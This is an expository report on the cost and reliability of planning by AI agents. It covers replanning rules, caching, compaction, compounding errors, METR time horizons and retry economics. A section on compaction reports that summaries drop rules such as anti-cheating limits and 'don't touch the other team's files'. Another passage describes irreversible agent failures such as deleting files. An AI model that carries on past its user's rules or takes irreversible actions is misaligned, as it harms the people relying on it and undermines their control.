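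The expert can also have a language model write the description, which lowers the person's cost to $140 as well, so much of the saving is available to anyone with access to a good model. An agent working alone could skip the check and pay only the $20, but it would risk acting on a wrong description.

An agent may still be faster than a person, because it can write a short description of the problem, run a planner and return to its task without waiting for anybody. A person has to stop and either write the description or ask someone else for one. The time saved matters most when the problem keeps changing, because each change may require a new description.

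## Keeping and revising a plan during a long task

A planning program can produce a new plan within seconds when the problem changes, but the agent has to detect the change first. Over hundreds of steps, it also has to keep track of what the plan was for. On a long task, these two jobs can use far more tokens than writing the original plan did.

### Why plans go out of date

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a program to use a newer version of a software library without changing another team's files. The agent plans to install the new version, fix the code that uses the library, and run the tests. The new version may lack a function that the program needs. The agent may also have made a wrong assumption when planning, for example that the tests cover the whole program. Or it may lose track of the rule about the other team's files as its context fills with code and error messages, and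 carry on with a plan that the user would no longer accept.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Davide Paglieri and colleagues call this gradual loss of usefulness "plan drift". It happens faster when the world changes quickly or when the planner understood the world poorly to begin with. It also depends on how detailed the plan is. In chess, "control the centre" stays useful for many moves but gives little guidance, while an exact list of moves tells the player what to do until the opponent does something unexpected.

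Detailed plans by language models are also more likely to contain mistakes from the start. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) had models predict the next actions in a task, given the results of the earlier ones. Every model became less accurate as the number of actions to predict rose from one to three. An agent that commits to several steps at once therefore makes fewer calls to the model but is more likely to get one of those steps wrong.

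### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues propose that an agent should replan when

planning advantage > cost of planning

The planning advantage is the expected value of continuing with a new plan, minus the expected value of continuing with the current one. The cost has three parts:

cost of planning = cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

The cost of tokens is the length of the new plan multiplied by a price per token. Delay matters to a robot that is about to drop something, but costs nothing in a game that waits for the player's turn. Instability is the harm that comes from changing plans too often. An agent that sets off for iron, turns back for wood after two steps, and then heads for the iron again may end up with neither. The researchers write this cost as

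cost of instability = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *f* is how often the agent replans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans, and *k* sets how much damage erratic behaviour does. Frequent replanning is harmless in this formula if the plans are perfect, and becomes more harmful as they get worse.

Suppose a new plan would improve the expected result by 50 cents, and its tokens and delay cost 14 cents. The agent should replan if instability costs less than the remaining 36 cents. With *k* at $1 and *Q* at 0.5, instability costs 50 cents for an agent that replans at every step, so it should keep its current plan. For an agent that replans at every fourth step, instability costs 12.5 cents, so it should switch to the new plan.

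The instability term is the formula's main addition to the stopping rule for people, and its least certain part. Nobody has measured *k* or *Q*, and the agents in the experiments never calculate them. Bad plans also count against replanning twice, because they both lower the planning advantage and increase the instability term. The formula is best read as an experimentally testable claim that planning can do harm even when tokens are free.

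### How often planning helped

The researchers tested the claim in two simulated environments. One is a graph search, where an agent moves through a network of connected points towards a target but sees only nearby connections, so it often runs into dead ends. The other, Crafter, is a survival game similar to Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and fight off creatures. They ran Llama-3.3-70B 100 times in each environment and varied how often it had to write a plan.

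In both environments, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or not planning at all. The table shows the scores in Crafter and the results for a much smaller model that the researchers trained.

| Model and training | When it planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
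| 70B, no extra training | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, practice only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, practice only | when it chose to | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples and practice | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples and practice | when it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning every four steps raised the large model's score by about a tenth compared with never planning, but used about 20 times as many tokens. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the gain in score.

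The graph search gives some evidence that instability was responsible. The researchers counted how often an agent returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, and agents that never planned also did it often, so planning occasionally made the route steadier than either. However, constant planning also fills the context with more text, which may distract the model, and the experiment can't separate this effect from instability.

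The best planning frequency also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the graph search the more it planned, possibly because the task was too easy to need a plan. In Crafter, it did much worse when it planned at every step, but partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for reasoning. That confusion is a formatting problem and provides little evidence about planning.

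A fixed schedule is crude, since an agent might need three new plans in ten steps and then none for the next fifty. The researchers first tried telling the models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either always or never. The researchers then trained the 8B model, first on 1,024 examples of the 70B model playing the game and planning at different intervals, and then by having the 8B model practise the game with rewards for progress.

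Both stages were necessary. With practice alone, the small model did worse when it could write plans than when it couldn't. With both, it scored 0.387, only 0.008 above the best result for the 70B model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The large model had no training in the game, so this isn't a fair comparison of model sizes. A more informative comparison is with the 8B model that received the same two stages of training without plans, which scored 0.089 lower.

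The trained agent's plans were still unreliable. According to a language model that judged them, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither finished the remaining plans, about two in five, in that time nor had a good reason to drop them. The same agent never collected diamonds using its own plans, but it did after about 20 attempts when a person wrote the plans, so it could carry out better plans than it could make.

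### Tests on newer agents

The Llama models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The agents in these experiments saw at most their last 16 observations, so the results are weak evidence about agents with hundreds of pages of history. More recent experiments test similar choices on stronger models, though on different tasks.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions that need several lookups. For example, to find out whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company, an agent has to look up Google's headcount, identify the parent company, look up its headcount, and compare the two. One agent called the model before every lookup. The other wrote the full plan at the start, ran it, and replanned only if a lookup failed.

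Making a full plan was usually about as accurate as working step by step and used far fewer tokens. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini got 90.1% right with a full plan and 91.2% step by step, but it read about 21,000 tokens per question with a full plan and 97,000 step by step. On another set, Gemini-3-Flash got 84.5% right with a full plan and only 69.1% step by step. It repeated a call with the same inputs on 29.3% of those questions when it worked step by step, and on 1.9% when it used a full plan. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the whole remaining plan after a failure leads the model to change its approach instead of repeating it.

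The one clear exception was questions that required searching Wikipedia, where Qwen3-235B got 61.5% right working step by step and 51.7% with a full plan. The method also relies on failures being easy to detect. A lookup that returns nothing triggers a new plan, but one that returns the wrong company looks like a success. The facts also stay the same while the agent works, whereas they might change during a negotiation.

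*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, controlling a simulated robot arm. The model either planned as it went or made a separate call beforehand to divide the task into parts. It succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts without the separate plan and 37 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The separate plan increased the running time from 13.9 to 16.5 minutes. The model reasoned at its highest effort setting in both cases, so it may have planned just as much without the separate call, and the result suggests only that a separate plan was unnecessary.

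Wu and colleagues then let the model issue several actions in a row without checking the results in between. Successes rose from 50 to 54 of 60 attempts, and the time fell from 14.6 to 10.5 minutes. The model used these sequences in about 30% of cases, typically for routines such as lowering an object, releasing it and withdrawing the arm. Checking after every movement in a familiar routine apparently took time without helping.

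An agent can also replan only when something unexpected happens. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner changed its plan only when the partner's behaviour contradicted the agent's expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps produced 43 new plans and a reward of 1,490, and two other triggers produced 119 and 169 new plans with similar rewards. If the result holds on other tasks, an agent could avoid most replanning with little loss of reward, but its expectations must be clear enough for it to recognise when something contradicts them.

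*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, says that how long an agent should act before it looks again is an open question, and that one interval is unlikely to suit every situation.

### The cost of rereading

Even an agent that never changes its plan has to keep reading it, because the software sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens, the total after *n* steps is

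*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the last call reads 200,000 tokens, but the agent reads 10.1 million tokens over the whole task. Doubling the number of steps to 200 roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million.

Caching reduces the price of processing the same text again. A model computes intermediate results for each token it processes, and the provider can store these and reuse them when a later call begins with the same text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices at the time of the study as $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens, and $10 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to the 100-step task and assumes that the provider has cached everything the model has read before.

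| How the agent handles its context | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads everything at full price | 10.1 million | $12.63 |
| Rereads everything, with caching | 10.1 million | $1.49 |
| Same, but replaces the context with a 4,000-token summary after every 25 steps | 3.1 million | $0.74 |

The last row includes the cost of writing three summaries, but no row includes the agent's other output. Writing 10,000 reasoning tokens for a new plan at every step would add $10, several times the cost of the cached reading. At these prices, rereading the plan at every step is much cheaper than replacing it.

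Real savings are smaller than in this example. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured them for four models that answered research questions by searching the web. Caching cut the cost by 41% to 80% with the best method for each model. Most of the saving came from 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of every call, so the figures may not apply to an agent whose context is mostly its own work.

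Caching also works only if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. If the instructions open with the current time, the provider has to process the whole text again on every call. Deleting old material can have the same effect. When Wu and colleagues removed old camera images from the robot's history, the model worked faster and succeeded about as often. But the share of input that came from the cache fell from over 95% to about 25%, and the number of tokens billed at full price rose seven- to eightfold.

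Caching doesn't shorten the context the model has to work with. *Slipstream* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the necessary information is still there, with reported losses from 13.9% to 85%. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the Gemini 2.5 models chose their next steps best early in a task and got worse as the history grew, but GPT-5 did best around the middle.

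Replanning also becomes slower and less predictable as the work goes on, according to *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), because a request for a new plan usually includes the task, recent events and a record of what has failed. Replanning may therefore be hardest late in a task, when the original plan has had the most time to go out of date.

### What summaries leave out

Most agent software now handles a long context by having the model summarise its work, discarding the history, and continuing from the summary. This is called compaction. It lowers the cost and removes distractions, but anything the summary omits is no longer in the agent's context.

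The losses are hard to detect from test scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long jobs such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They triggered a summary whenever the context reached a set size, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the smallest size, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every size. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers with few summaries and 0.38 with many.

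The rules fared worse than the scores. The program-building task had three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything that wasn't its own work. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

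Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets its progress can look at the files it has written, but a rule such as "don't touch the other team's files" may appear only in the conversation. This also explains why compaction looks safer in benchmarks than it is, since benchmark goals stay fixed and the agent's progress remains on disk. But the evidence about the three rules comes from only two programs, and an agent may obey a rule that its summary omits.

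Telling the model to preserve the rules may not be enough. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to compress the text while keeping safety rules, but its summaries kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% by the fifth. An agent can therefore turn an acceptable plan into an unacceptable one even when nothing in the world has changed, because it revises the plan without the original limits.

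A simple remedy is to keep the goal, the rules and the current plan in a separate text that the software adds to every call. If this text is 1,000 tokens long, 100 calls add 100,000 tokens, about 1% of the 10.1 million in the example. The text has to be in the context, not just on disk. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could open, no model scored higher, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower. The software or the agent also has to update the text when the plan changes, or the agent will follow the old plan.

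Agents can also store plans for reuse in later tasks, which spreads the cost of planning as training does. *AgenticCache* (2026) tested this with simulated physical tasks. On the standard ones, reusing plans nearly halved the time GPT-5 took and lowered the cost from $5.32 to $3.94, without reducing its success rate. On longer tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell slightly, from 82.2% to 80.6%, while two smaller models improved. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, stored short pieces of advice drawn from problems that models had already worked on. With this advice, one model solved mathematics problems about as accurately for less than half the cost. Another solved more programming problems but cost 4.8% more, because it had to read the advice. Neither study shows whether stored plans remain useful over weeks of work on one project.

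### How much the cost varies

The arithmetic above assumes that every step adds the same amount of text. In practice, an agent may open one file or forty, and nobody knows beforehand how many. In *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, a summary from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Smith (2026) reports that the same agent's token use on the same task varied by a factor of up to 30, and that models underestimated how many tokens they would use.

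In the underlying study, Bai and colleagues ran eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each repair four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mainly because they kept rereading their context. The researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending most closely and found that rereading was its largest cost at every stage of the work, even with caching.

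The factor of 30 is an extreme case. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, which looks more like unproductive repetition than careful planning.

The researchers also had each model estimate its token use before starting the task. The model could first explore the code and run tests, and it received a worked example of an estimate. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. The estimate cost less than 6% of the price of the task for GPT-5.2, but two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the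 repair itself.

This is a problem for any rule that compares the value of planning with its cost, because the agent doesn't know the cost. The agent may still be able to get a rough estimate beforehand. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap test run can help predict what a coding task will cost, and that describing the task more carefully can substantially reduce spending in some cases.

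Expert programmers' estimates of how long a professional would need for each repair don't predict an agent's token use well either. Repairs that they expected to take longer tended to use more tokens, but 6.7% of those rated under 15 minutes used more than the average repair rated over an hour. An agent can therefore use many tokens on a job that looks trivial to the person who assigns it.

### How people keep and revise plans

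A person who returns to a project after a weekend relies mostly on memory and a few notes, which takes little effort. Rereading the 200,000 tokens in the example, or roughly 150,000 words, would take a person about ten hours at 250 words a minute. An agent can reread them for 2.5 cents at the cached price, but it has to do so at every step. People also forget details, so their advantage is clearer in effort than in accuracy.

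People also tend to keep a plan once they start it. Shaozhe Cheng, Tao Gao and colleagues tested this in 2023 with simple navigation games that offered two equally good destinations. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed players off course and made the other destination better. Players often kept heading for the original one, whereas a program that chose the best action at each step would have switched. The researchers suggest that such commitment saves mental work and makes a person's behaviour easier for others to predict.

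In terms of the replanning rule, people act as though instability were very harmful. This keeps them from wandering like the agents that planned at every step. It does little harm when the two options are nearly equal, but much more when the plan is failing. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether to pay for the last tenth of a project to build an aircraft after a competitor had brought out a better one. About 85% said yes, compared with only 17% when the question described the same spending without any earlier investment. The case was imaginary, but money already spent should not have affected the answers.

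Language-model agents don't seem to abandon hopeless plans more easily than people do, even though they have no career or reputation to protect. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on 100 repairs that every model failed than on those that every model solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Some of that is reasonable, since harder problems deserve more effort, but the researchers think the models lack a reliable way to recognise when they should stop.

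People underestimate how long their plans will take, much as the models underestimated how many tokens they would use. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. In a further experiment, people predicted more accurately when they had to connect the task with similar ones they had done before. An example also helped the models. When Bai and colleagues removed the worked estimate from the instructions, the two models they retested underestimated their token use by even more.

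## How errors raise the cost of a plan that works

An unnoticed error can waste the whole run even when the plan was good, whereas a task that uses more tokens than expected can still succeed. Longer tasks have more chances for such an error.

### How small errors add up

If every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *r* independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps is *r*^*n*.

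| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making errors ten times rarer lets an agent take on a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

This arithmetic assumes that any error ruins the task. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, but notices 90% of its errors and spends five extra steps fixing each one. It then completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, as often as an agent that is 99.9% reliable on each step and never corrects anything. If failures are discovered only at the end, an agent with a 1% error rate that never corrects itself needs an average of 2.7 full runs per success, or 273 steps. The agent that corrects itself needs about 116, or about 161 if each correction takes 50 steps.

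*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length. A curve that assumes a constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, where one wrong edit made every later step wrong.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues, based on 23,392 runs by ten models, that success falls faster as tasks get longer than independent errors would predict. The evidence for this comes from particular models. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would give 33.0%. The average across the ten models fell more slowly than independent errors would predict, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%. Longer tasks may also differ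 from short ones in how hard each step is.

### Following a plan that is already correct

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary that matched words to numbers and a list of words, and only had to look up each word and add its number to a running total.

Even models that were almost perfect on a single step failed over long runs. They became less accurate as the run went on, partly because a model made more mistakes when its context already contained mistakes. The researchers tested this by inserting errors into the record of the model's earlier answers. Larger models kept going for longer but still had this problem, while writing out reasoning before each answer largely removed it. Reasoning therefore makes long runs more reliable, but the user pays for reasoning tokens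 even on steps that look trivial.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a different approach, called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The model already had a method for choosing moves, so the task also tested its ability to carry out a plan.

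MAKER made each move a separate task, so that one call to the model didn't have to read a long history of earlier moves. It then used voting to correct errors. As *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the rule, the system keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

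1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

where *p* is the chance that a single call is right. Suppose each call is wrong one time in 500.

| Lead required | Average calls per move | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Tripling the number of calls therefore makes success almost certain on a task that would otherwise be hopeless. At a tenth of a cent per call, the 3.2 million calls would cost about $3,200. That is expensive for the Towers of Hanoi, because a short conventional program can list all the moves in about a second, but it is cheap for a million correct steps if no such program exists.

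Most work is harder to divide than the puzzle, where the positions of the pegs give the model everything it needs for the next move and two answers are easy to compare. An agent redesigning a program can't always tell which earlier decisions matter for the next one, and two different edits may both be right.

Voting also needs the errors to differ from one call to the next. If a model gets one kind of step wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way, requiring a lead of three votes selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 98% of the time. MAKER tries to avoid such shared errors by discarding answers whose form suggests that something has gone wrong. It finished the puzzle without a mistake, so there was evidently no kind of move that the model usually got wrong in the same way.

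### Measuring reliability by the length of the task

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They gave agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

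METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

For someone buying plans, the 80% horizon is often more useful than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, and that both had doubled roughly every 205 days.

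In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents fail more often on longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person. If so, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

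The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a two-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

Ord tested the ratio on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, and found it close enough given the noise in the data. Later models on METR's original set of tasks moved away from it. (The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are those that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed from METR.)

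| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The estimates have wide margins of error, but all four ratios are below the prediction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

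### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Ord anticipated one possible reason in a footnote. Tasks of the same length may have different failure rates because some are harder, even if each task's rate is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 minutes on half the tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 29 minutes, because it is already failing many of the hard tasks. The rate doesn't reach 50% until about 174 minutes, because the agent still completes nearly all the easy ones. The ratio of these two times is about 0.16, half of what Ord predicted, although every task follows his model exactly. More variation in difficulty can lower the ratio further.

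METR's repeated runs show that difficulty varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Most of the 80% horizons in the table fall within that 2 to 30 minute range, where a small difference in reliability can move the horizon by many minutes.

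In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second. But the horizon curves don't imply this, as Ruiqi Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks on which failure becomes more likely as the work continues.

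Zhao uses repeated runs to distinguish these possibilities. If runs of the same task usually agree, much of the gradual decline in the average curve must come from differences between tasks, and each task's own curve must be steeper than the average. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent.

Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. On METR's original tasks, the results for five leading models, including GPT-5, suggested that failure rates rise as a task goes on. That would fit with Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes lead to more mistakes. But on the newer set of tasks, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. It also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and AI tools did much of the mathematics, although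 Zhao checked the proofs himself. The safest conclusion is that Ord's constant failure rate is a useful rule of thumb for a single kind of task, but a bad way to predict a 99% horizon from a 50% horizon.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 320 minutes. Early estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 on the new set were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07. METR soon corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the estimates for recent models. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The set contains too few tasks that such a model fails.

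METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A program could mark the answers to all the earlier tasks, so the time horizons measured on them may overstate how long an agent can work reliably when success is a matter of judgement.

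Other work suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

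OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides another test of Ord's rule, using results from the company's own research work. In October 2026, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded on 35%, up from 13%. Because the longer tasks take about twice as long, the rule predicts that their success rate will be the square of the rate for the shorter tasks, or 21% in October and 5% in March. The actual rates were higher, so success fell more slowly with task length than the rule predicts.

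The mix of tasks probably explains this too. The agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short time, but real work is closer to what someone delegating a plan would ask for.

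### When trying again is not enough

The basic formula for cost per success divides the combined cost of one attempt and its check by the probability of success. It needs changes when checks are expensive, failures share a cause, or a failure can't be undone.

**Checking costs more than trying.** Suppose an attempt costs $2, an expert's check costs $50, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success costs $520, nearly all of it for the expert. A cheap test before the expert sees the plan can bring this down:

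cost per success = (attempt + cheap test + share passed on × expert check) / (probability of success × share of good plans passed on)

If the test costs $1, passes every good plan and rejects 80% of the bad ones, the expert sees 28% of the plans and each plan that works costs $170. If the test also rejects half the good plans, that cost rises to $290, still well below the $520 it would be without the test. Such tests are often available for software but usually not for a merger or a scientific project, where the buyer may do better to pay for a more reliable first attempt.

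Repeated attempts can fail for the same reason, because an agent that lacks some piece of knowledge will still lack it on the next attempt. The table is based on GPT-5's pattern on METR's tasks, with an assumed success rate of 50% on the mixed third. It also assumes that an attempt and its check cost $7, and that the user stops after a success or at a fixed limit.

| Limit on attempts | Tasks solved if retries were independent | Tasks actually solved | Cost per solved task |
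|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | $14 |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | $18 |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | $25 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | $46 |

If retries were independent, each solved task would cost $14 whatever the limit on attempts. Here, raising the limit from four to ten costs about $700 for each extra task solved, because most of the money goes on tasks that the agent never solves. Using another model, giving the agent more information or asking a person makes more sense than a fifth attempt. However, another model may fail on the same tasks, and having models discuss their answers can lead them to agree on a wrong one.

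**A failure cannot be undone.** An agent may delete the only copy of a file, or send a confidential document to the wrong person. Such a failure does damage and also rules out another attempt. Averaged over many tasks, the formula becomes

cost per success = (attempt + check + probability of an irreversible failure × damage) / probability of success

If an attempt and its check cost $7, half of attempts succeed, and 5% cause an irreversible failure that does $10,000 of damage, each success costs $1,014 on average. About one task in eleven never gets done. If a $20 review before the agent acts catches nine in ten of these failures, the cost per success falls to $154. Reviewing every action would cost far more on a long task, so an agent first needs to recognise which of its actions are irreversible.

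The average is also less useful here than in the other cases. A company with thousands of similar tasks can treat the damage as a running cost, but someone with only one attempt cares about how likely it is to succeed. Low token prices can make more simulation and checking affordable before that attempt, but they don't make a second one possible.

### How people compare

The closest comparison is with the skilled professionals METR hires to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In Kwa and colleagues' data, their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half, which is between the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes).

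People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. With a half-life of an hour and a half, they should succeed on about 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks. They actually succeeded on more than 20% at twelve hours. (Ord gives the twelve-hour prediction as 6.25%, but his own rule of squaring the rate for each doubling produces the lower figure.)

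Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve combines people of different abilities, and the most able may account for most of the successes on long tasks, just as easy tasks can account for most of an agent's successes. The difference between people and newer models may also be small. The curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives it a success rate of about 21% on twelve-hour tasks, close to the human figure, although this extends the curve well beyond the range where GPT-5 usually succeeds.

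Agents have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 GPT-4 model with 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt instead of repeating the action that had failed. It still struggled when tasks gave no clear feedback or required it to look for relevant information without being told to.

METR usually times people by averaging only their successful attempts, which makes them look more efficient than they are. If half of all attempts at a two-hour task fail, and the failures take as long as the successes, each completed task takes four hours of human work on average. When ErnestScribbler counted failed attempts too, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

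## What people and AI agents cost for the same work, and where prices are heading

Time horizons measure the length of tasks an agent can complete, but not the cost of each attempt. An agent that matches a professional's success rate on two-hour tasks might cost one dollar per attempt or a thousand.

The price of finished work is the easiest to compare, because hardly anyone bills for planning separately. A programmer's invoice doesn't separate time spent thinking from time spent typing, and an agent's bill combines reasoning about the plan with reading files, writing code and fixing mistakes.

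A lower total price therefore may not mean that planning costs less. Suppose a person charges $120 for a job and an agent charges $30, and each price includes $15 for planning. The agent costs a quarter as much, but the whole saving comes from carrying out the plan.

### The hourly cost of an agent

In late 2025, Toby Ord proposed comparing agents with people by their "hourly cost". This is the cost of having an agent attempt a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a person. If the attempt costs $20 and a person would take two hours, the hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

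Ord worked from a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows with spending on tokens. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model because METR keeps increasing the budget until the model stops improving, and sometimes goes well past that point. On the chart, extra spending at first lengthens the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. The cost reaches a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot, and then rises as the horizon levels off.

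| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
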